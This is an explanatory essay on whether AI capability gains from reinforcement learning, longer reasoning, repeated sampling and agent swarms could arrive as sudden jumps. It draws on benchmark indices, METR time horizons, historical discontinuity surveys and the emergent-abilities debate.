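# Whether capability gains from test-time compute and reinforcement learning could be discontinuous

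## How reasoning models are trained, used and measured

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Until 2024, developers made these models more capable mostly by making them bigger and training them on more text. Since then, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning (RL) and test-time compute. In RL, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A reasoning model is one trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

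### Pretraining

Training starts with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. Developers run a very large body of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of these predictions, the network is a base model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from this simple process.

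A base model has learned a great deal of mathematics, but it only continues text, so when given an exam question it may write either a solution or the next exam question.

### Reinforcement learning on one maths problem

A training problem might be "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", to which the answer is 24. The model might write eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A program compares the last line of each attempt with 24 and scores a match 1 and anything else 0. If three attempts are right and five are wrong, the algorithm changes the parameters to make the text of the three right attempts a little more likely and the text of the five wrong ones a little less likely. It then repeats the process with other problems, many thousands of times.

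A score that a program can compute in this way is a verifiable reward, and the task, its grader and any tools the model may use make up an environment. The grader in this example checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 24 through faulty working earns full marks. According to an early-2025 primer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with this kind of rule. Over many problems, though, sound working reaches the right answer more often than luck does, so training mostly reinforces sound working. Long chains of reasoning can emerge from RL alone, because they score better. This happened in R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, which had no worked examples to copy. DeepSeek trained R1 itself on thousands of long worked solutions before the RL began.

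If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the scores contain no information about which attempt was better, and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the method needs a base model that already sometimes succeeds, and earlier models rarely did on hard problems.

Reinforcement learning also needs fast, automated grading. Proof checkers can verify mathematical proofs and test suites can check code, both at great scale. A robot arm, however, may need several minutes for each attempt at loading a dishwasher, and no program can quickly determine whether a cut in a video is good. For these reasons, Epoch AI expected reasoning models to become superhuman at mathematics well before they could reliably do ordinary office work on a computer.

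### Thinking for longer

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it generates, so if it answers immediately, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. The model can use more computation by first writing out its working, called a chain of thought. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input, so the model can build on it in later steps. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much computation as a chain of 1,000.

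Users can also use test-time compute in parallel, by running the same problem a hundred times, for example, and keeping the most common answer or, if a checker exists, any answer that passes. Researchers report a related measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Asking the original GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its answers somewhat, but the returns diminished sharply as the chains of thought got longer. Reinforcement learning (RL) made long chains useful enough to justify the compute. RL uses compute during training, while longer thinking uses it every time the model runs, but the RL training largely determines how much longer thinking can improve the answers. Longer thinking also contributes to later training, because once a grader has confirmed an answer, the chain of thought behind it becomes training data for the next model.

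Charts of these gains need careful reading. Here is an invented case in which a model's score rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in thinking:

| Tokens of thought per problem | Score | Extra tokens for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | – |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

On a logarithmic axis, every factor of ten takes up the same width, so 1,000 to 10,000 is as wide as 100,000 to 1,000,000. The four scores fall on a straight line. Progress is steady in one sense, but each ten-point gain required an increase ten times as large as the one before. On an ordinary axis, the same curve rises steeply and then goes nearly flat.

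When the vertical axis is the logarithmic one, a straight line instead means that the measured quantity is growing exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor at each equal step. Both kinds of chart are common in this field, and people mix them up.

### From bigger models to agents

For several years, developers mainly planned to improve models by scaling them up. They had found scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute (counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP). These curves let them predict roughly what a larger training run would yield before they paid for it. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold step.

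OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had trained the model. The method was simple and cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the RL phase cost around $1 million, at a time when leading labs often spent tens of millions on pretraining. Other labs soon had reasoning models too.

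*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes from OpenAI's own figures that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It attributes nearly all the progress in between to reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. Pretraining has since started to improve again, so the newer methods have added to it rather than replaced it.

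Developers next gave reasoning models tools so they could work as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, perhaps for hundreds of steps. RL can train agents with little change, because an environment can be a whole software project with a hidden set of tests. By early 2026, agents could complete some programming tasks that take a person most of a working day or longer. In November 2026, evaluators were adding far longer tasks to their tests, along with open-ended ones that no program can grade.

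### Pretraining loss

Three yardsticks recur in the debate over sudden progress, and pretraining loss is the oldest. Developers take text that the model has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i .$$

A lower loss, $L$, is better. Many researchers report perplexity, $e^L$, which carries the same information. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens.

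The test text must be "held out", meaning absent from the training data, or the model could score well from memory. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the company has published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed set of this code.

Loss changes smoothly and, unlike an exam score, never hits a ceiling. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on the RL stage at all. This is a serious gap here, because a sudden gain from RL or from longer thinking could leave the loss curve unchanged. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example: GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due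 to RL. Loss is also hard to compare between companies' models, because it varies with the test text and with how each model splits text into tokens.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, reflect the effects of RL. But a benchmark can distinguish between models only in the few years after they all fail it and before they all score above 90%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale that covers a wider range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which adapts statistics that school examiners use to compare pupils who took different tests.

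The index assigns each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} .$$

When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the models' test scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

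A benchmark's slope affects how sudden a capability gain looks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this scale, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same underlying gain would look like a leap to somebody who watched only ARC-AGI, which is a good reason to distrust any claim of a sudden jump that rests on one benchmark.

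Summarising a model's capabilities in a single number is only partly fair. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the 17 benchmarks that Epoch AI compared. But a highly specialised model can excel in its own field and still get a low ECI, so a jump confined to mathematics, for example, would look smaller on the index than it was. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also inflate their scores by tuning models to popular benchmarks. The scale is also linear only in theory. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on it, but this is a property of the statistical model that nobody has measured in the world.

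### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find this time horizon, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do tasks that take from seconds to many hours, and times them. For some tasks it uses estimated times instead. An agent then attempts each task several times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is measured in human working time, and the agent usually finishes much sooner. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also have a much higher or lower chance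 than 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The estimate of any one model's time horizon is rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limit. The long-run trend is much more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves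 by a factor of 2.3. This makes a jump hard to identify early, because it would first appear as one or two models far above the trend line, and the measure is least reliable for single models.

Time horizons may also be an uneven measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. The time horizon of a model improving at a constant rate would therefore rise quickly through that range, which would look like a jump, and then slow down.

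The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Most come from software work, and METR's original ones are self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic grader. METR (2026) notes that anything a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment, so the horizon tends to favor the skills that labs train. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's November 2026 update added work that calls for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's results among the ECI's inputs, so an upturn in both measures would count as less than two independent confirmations.

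Reinforcement learning and test-time compute have quickly made models much better. Could either method, or a successor, raise the ability of AI all at once, by an amount that would otherwise have taken years? A society would find such a jump far harder to prepare for than fast but gradual progress.

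## What counts as a discontinuity

Testing the claim that AI will jump requires specifying the size of the jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020), a survey of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. The survey excludes jumps of less than 10 years, and classifies those of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything bigger as large.

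### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a measure stood at $y_0$ at time $t_0$ and had been rising by $r$ a year. At time $t_1$ a new record reaches $y_1$. The size of the discontinuity, in years, is the observed level minus the extrapolated level, divided by the earlier yearly rate:

$$D = \frac{y_1 - \left[\,y_0 + r\,(t_1 - t_0)\right]}{r}$$

A hypothetical index of AI ability stands at 150 and has been rising by 10 points a year. A year later, a new model scores 175. The old trend would have reached 160, so the model is 15 points ahead, and $D$ is 1.5 years. That would be a major release, but the model would have needed to score 260 to reach the ten-year threshold.

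For a measure that grows exponentially, the same formula applies to its logarithm, which means counting doublings. If time horizons double every six months, ten years of progress is 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million. To jump ten years ahead of a model with a one-hour horizon, the next model would have to handle tasks that take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. A ten-year threshold that suits ships and bridges is extremely strict for AI. A jump of two or three years would fall well short of it and could still leave governments no time to react. It makes more sense to ask how many years of progress a jump represents than whether it counts as a discontinuity.

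Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly showed something else, and they chose the period by judgment. For example, the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. AI Impacts therefore reserves the label "robust" for jumps that clearly depart from a well-established trend.

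The group also excludes first appearances, because any invention takes the number of its kind from zero to one. This formula would count that as infinitely many years of progress, which is uninformative.

### How rare jumps have been

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from readers, social media, a bounty and image searches for steep graphs. It found usable data for 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of those trends contained at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress, and there were 88 such jumps in all. Only ten events produced a robust jump of a century or more. Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph was worth about 2,000 years in message speed.

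Some famous inventions caused no ten-year jump in the trends the survey examined. Penicillin, for example, caused none in the trend for American deaths from syphilis. The survey's two AI trends also contained no such jump. They covered the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around the time of AlexNet, the neural network that won a major contest in 2012.

Averaged over the trends, large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years, but they accounted for 14% of all the progress. Jumps were more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship (4.6 per trend), than in measures closer to a product's actual purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker (0.3 per trend, none of them large). General ability in AI is more like the second kind of measure, which is mild evidence for smooth progress, although this evidence rests on only six trends.

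These figures make a poor base rate. AI Impacts picked its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and says the results give at most a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big discontinuity at some point, and guessed that about four, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The author based these judgments mostly on encyclopedia entries, without calculations, then raised the estimate for AI to about 30%, at perhaps 2% a year, and admitted that the adjustment followed no principle.

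A commenter on that essay added that broad fields such as robotics contain many technologies, so a jump in at least one is unsurprising. It is unclear whether AI is more like robotics or like a single machine.

A harsher objection, raised in the discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, is that a historian with enough freedom to choose the measure and time window can make any invention look continuous, so a finding of continuity is empty. For example, AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of a given amount of explosive power when nuclear weapons arrived. The same freedom also lets people manufacture jumps. The best defence is to fix the measure before the event, which is possible for AI because measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon already exist. The history of ships and telegraphs justifies little more than a low starting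 estimate of the chance of a discontinuity in any particular year.

### Trend breaks, spending and hidden models

A lasting change of speed is a trend break, and it need not involve a jump. In this invented example, the index had been gaining 10 points a year:

| Year | Old trend | Trend break | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 220 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 230 |
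| 4 | 140 | 170 | 240 |

The jump puts the index ten years ahead of the old trend in a single step. The trend break takes until year 11 to put it equally far ahead, which gives people a decade to notice. Jumps and trend breaks often occur together. In 1987, the record temperature for superconductors jumped by 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* counts 15 trends whose speed changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick count, but it suggests that a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

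Fast growth can be smooth. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years while staying on its trend, so $D$ is zero throughout. Someone who checks on it only every three years will still be surprised each time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* likewise distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous.

A sudden increase in spending can also cause a jump. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, which was only months old. In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader said GPT-3 continued a known scaling law, so any discontinuity was in the investment and not in the technology. Another replied that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps also came from sudden spending. Both points are correct. Researchers can separate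 the effects of spending and new technology by plotting ability against compute instead of date. If a surprising model still lies on the old curve, its developer got the gain by spending more on known methods, though people affected by the model will still care how suddenly it arrived.

Outsiders can estimate the limits on spending. The first reader estimated that even a secret trillion-dollar project, at a time when projects cost $100 million, would jump ahead by slightly under four years of growth in training compute at the then-current rate.

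Secrecy can produce an apparent jump with no change in methods or spending. Suppose a lab's best model scores 110, 120, 130 and 140 in successive years, but the lab releases only the first and last models. The public sees a 30-point leap. The formula subtracts the three years that passed, so $D$ is again zero. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats a century of stagnation the same way if it is followed by all of that century's expected progress at once. Outsiders can make this correction only if they know roughly when the lab reached each level, which matters for judging test cases such as o1 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

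### How smooth gains can look sudden

Some measures make steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and a model must get every step right to succeed. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, its chance of success is $p^n$.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
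| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a model goes from five mistakes in a hundred steps to one in a thousand, tests on 10-step tasks will show a good system getting better, while tests on 100-step tasks will show a useless system becoming reliable.

This can also distort the formula's result. If the error rate per step halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, success on 100-step tasks rises from 0.003% to 0.6% to 8%. Extrapolating the first year's gain in a straight line predicts 1.2% instead of 8%, so the formula gives a discontinuity of more than 11 years, even though the error rate has none. An exponential extrapolation doesn't work either, since it predicts a success rate of 132%.

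Real mistakes are not independent, because an agent can catch and fix an error, or misread the assignment and fail at every later step. The arithmetic still shows why a sudden rise in a pass rate is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated discontinuous gains since 2022, mostly in pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's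 developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and roughly eight times the compute.

(The word has a second meaning. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some papers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it. Such an ability can arrive as gradually as any other.)

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates the jump. Their model is the one in the table above, with tokens in place of steps. If a sum has a five-digit answer and earns a point only when every digit is right, accuracy is roughly $p^5$, which stays near zero and then rises sharply as $p$ improves smoothly. Counting the wrong digits instead gives about $5(1-p)$, which falls steadily.

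"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only fully correct answers counted, performance improved suddenly as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was gradual. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring, because the earlier tests had been too small to distinguish a low score from zero.

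Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which many of the claims came. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the model ranks the right option first and nothing otherwise. On multiple-choice tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, the jump disappeared when the score reflected the probability the model gave each option. The group also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

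Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and found that models' loss on six emergent tasks was already improving while scores were flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps whose success rates multiply.

Du, Zeng and colleagues gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models and plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were two school and professional exams and two sets of maths word problems, with one of each in English and one in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.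 For the two exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice, which is a continuous quantity.

Scoring does not explain every apparent discontinuity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

The threshold that Du and colleagues found is a poor example of a jump. Scores climbed gradually as the loss fell below it, which is closer to a trend break. The change was also confined to particular tests, while scores on others rose smoothly. For general ability to jump, many skills would have to improve quickly and at the same time. The shared loss threshold of 2.2 suggests that skills can at least start improving together, but this evidence comes from only four tests of two broad kinds.

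### When a threshold matters anyway

If a model's error rate falls smoothly while its success rate on long tasks rises sharply, Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the model itself is improving smoothly, but an employer who needs the whole task done may still experience a real jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, leaves open whether such an ability should count as emergent. For anyone concerned with consequences, the better question is whether a model becomes useful only past some threshold.

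The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped discontinuously in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this made no difference to crossing speeds until one could fly the whole way without stopping. The first to do so was around four times as fast as the best liners, and AI Impacts estimates that the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Someone who had tracked both the range and the speed of aircraft could have predicted the jump. The number of steps an AI agent can complete without a fatal mistake is a kind of range, so forecasters can track it in the same way.

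In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds often produce jumps in value. If a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second, manufacturers will spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the first fast gun will be so expensive that buyers gain little at first. AI Impacts offers this as a theoretical argument and cites nuclear weapons as one case that fits. However, cost is a narrow measure of value. Early nuclear bombs let one aircraft destroy a city, whatever they cost per unit of explosive power.

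Users can often pay to cross a capability threshold early by running a model repeatedly. If a program can check the results, a model that succeeds 37% of the time needs about three attempts per success, and one that succeeds 0.6% of the time needs about 170. Even 170 attempts may be affordable for a valuable proof, and as models improve, the price falls without any sudden change in what users can get. People can also smooth the transition by correcting the steps that a model gets wrong.

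Neither remedy works where nobody can easily check the result, or where one failure does lasting damage. In those cases a success rate of 37% is of little use, while 99% may be very useful. Human help also slows the work. AI Impacts concedes that a computer that reacts quickly but drives unsafely cannot make a human driver react as quickly. An agent whose work needs checking every few minutes goes no faster than the person checking it. Once it is reliable enough to run alone, it can work at its own speed, day and night and in many copies, even if the last improvement in its error rate was small.

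## What more test-time compute buys

A developer can improve a trained model's results by letting it think for longer, running it many times, steering it through a search, or having many copies work together. None of this needs further training, so a developer with enough money might be able to cause a sudden jump in capability just by spending more on compute. Whether that works depends above all on having a way to recognise a right answer.

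### Ways to spend it

The simplest option is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. This needs no separate checker, because the model checks its own work as it writes and tries something else when it finds a contradiction. It learned these habits in RL on chains of a certain length, and they may stop helping on much longer ones. Some methods improve results only up to the largest amount of compute per task used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for methods that keep improving results beyond that point, and thinks labs are still learning to master them. If a model can use such methods, an evaluator who tests it with a modest amount of compute will underestimate what it can do with more.

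Long chains of reasoning are limited by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who has written essays on AI scaling, gives the window of GPT-5.6 Sol as a million tokens. Past that length, the system has to replace its earlier working with a summary, which loses detail. Ord guesses that the gains would then continue at a slightly lower rate, but the usual scaling charts stop before that point.

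Time is the other limit. A chain of thought 10,000 times as long takes at least 10,000 times as long to write, so an answer that took a minute would take about a week, and one that took an hour would take about 14 months.

In a 2026 essay, Ord asked whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the time. People may gain more on very long jobs, because somebody who spends a year on a problem learns from the work and becomes better at it. A model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so it can use only the lessons that fit in its context window or its notes. If so, extra compute will help a model more with a two-hour task than with a two-year one. Tillman's compute extrapolation suggests that this disadvantage is shrinking.

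Running many attempts at once avoids the wait. If a program can check the answers, only one attempt needs to be right. Choosing the most common answer instead works only when the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gets a sum right 30% of the time and makes no particular mistake more than 10% of the time. The right answer will almost certainly win a vote among a hundred attempts. But if one mistake turns up 40% of the time, adding attempts makes that mistake more likely to win. Voting is also little use for proofs, programs and essays, because two good ones rarely match word for word.

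Guided search checks the work before it is complete. Imagine a proof with ten steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. A complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries. If something can check each step as it comes, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. No other method reduces the number of tries this much, but it requires a checker that can distinguish a promising partial proof from a dead end, which is close to being good at mathematics. Confirming that each step is valid isn't enough. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do that, but it doesn't show whether a valid step helps to complete the proof, so a search can go on forever through valid but pointless steps.

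### One problem flips while the average climbs

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. It fails with probability $1-p$, and if the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, 100 attempts give a 10% chance of success, 1,000 give 63% and 10,000 make success almost certain. When $p$ is small, the formula is approximately $1-e^{-pk}$, so only the product of $p$ and $k$ matters. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% requires increasing that product from about 0.1 to 2.3, which takes 22 times as many attempts. If a developer raises the number of attempts a hundredfold at a time, a problem can go from rarely being solved to almost always being solved in a single step.

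The table lists five invented problems, each ten times as hard as the one above it. The columns give the number of attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | ~100% |
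| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

Each problem goes abruptly from unsolved to solved, but the average climbs by 13 to 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, because each increase brings one more problem within reach. That is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Newspapers will report the newly solved problem, particularly if it is famous, but a plot of the average will show nothing unusual.

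The line is straight because these five difficulties are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If a thousand problems all had success rates close to 0.1%, the average would rise as sharply as the success rate on each problem. So repeated attempts could produce a broad jump if many valuable tasks were about equally hard and slightly beyond what current compute can solve. A benchmark made of very similar puzzles may well fit this description. The work people do is much more varied, and it would be surprising if most of it became feasible with the same amount of compute.

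### Where the formula fails

The $p$ in the formula is the success rate on one problem, but people usually know only an average over many. Suppose a model scores 0.1% on a set of 1,000 hard problems. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each, 10,000 attempts per problem would solve nearly all of them. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other 999, 10,000 attempts per problem would still solve only that one. Errors correlate in this way when all the attempts share a blind spot, such as a misread question or a false belief from the training data, and copies of one model share most of their blind spots.

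A $p$ very close to zero is just as bad. If a proof needs an idea that the model comes up with once in a trillion attempts, no realistic budget will reach it by repetition. Testing can't easily distinguish a problem like this from one that more attempts would solve. A thousand failures in a row show only that $p$ is probably below about 0.3%. The true value could be 0.1%, in which case a few thousand more attempts would probably solve the problem, or it could be a billionth. A forecaster who sees only failures cannot tell these apart, which is one way a smooth process can surprise people.

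Imperfect checkers cause a different kind of failure. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, and the model is right once in 1,000 attempts. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 999 are wrong answers that pass, so about ten of every eleven accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't change that ratio. Heavy sampling therefore works much better for formal proofs, where false passes are very rare, than for medical advice or business plans.

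The best-known early case of heavy test-time compute use showed a much smaller gain than the table's 20 points per tenfold increase. In December 2024, OpenAI ran a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported scores of 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. About 170 times as many attempts added 12 points, or roughly five points per tenfold increase, although scores do rise more slowly as they near the maximum.

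The expensive run cost over $1,000 per puzzle. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, that o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in minutes. The older GPT-4o had scored around 5%, and most of the improvement over that score was already present at six attempts. That improvement came from a model that RL had taught to use long chains of thought, and the extra spending raised the score only modestly.

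### Teams of agents

Agents that share results can build on each other's work, so the formula for independent attempts no longer describes them. Fortune (2026) reported in January on an experiment in which Cursor, which makes a coding tool, organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges to build a web browser, with purpose-built software to coordinate them. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, expected that people would have to design such organisations carefully. By October, in *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had concluded that he was wrong and that AI can also learn to organise work.

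The teams of agents have also grown. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check from end to end, written by dozens of agents. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database had also written one. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents didn't have to discover whether the theorem was true, and they could check their work as they went.

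How much does a bigger team add? Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling*, which *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) quotes, treats a swarm as another way to spend test-time compute. In Ord's data, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used half as many, and because they ran side by side, the team could finish in half the time. Economists who study research teams describe this with a "stepping on toes" parameter, $\lambda$. A team of $N$ agents that write $T$ tokens each performs like one agent that writes

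$$T_{\text{effective}} = N^{\lambda}\,T .$$

If four agents count as two, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Ord estimates that, overall, ten times the agents are worth 3 to 5 times the tokens, which puts $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The shortfall compounds with each tenfold increase, so by the same rule 10,000 agents are worth only 80 to 600 times the tokens of one.

On these figures, a swarm is an inefficient way to increase ability but a good way to save time, which matters more for whether capabilities could jump. Without a swarm, a developer who wanted to use 10,000 times the usual compute on a one-hour problem would have to wait over a year, and by then a better model would probably have solved it. With a swarm, the developer can use that compute this week. Swarms therefore remove a delay that would have spread such gains out over time.

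Adding agents can shorten a task only so far, because some steps have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps of an hour each, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 50 steps long. One agent needs 1,000 hours. Twenty agents need at least 50 hours, and 10,000 agents still need at least 50. Chai argues that, under suitable conditions, simulations of such networks can roughly predict how a swarm's performance will grow with its size. If so, gains from adding agents should be as easy to forecast as those from longer thinking.

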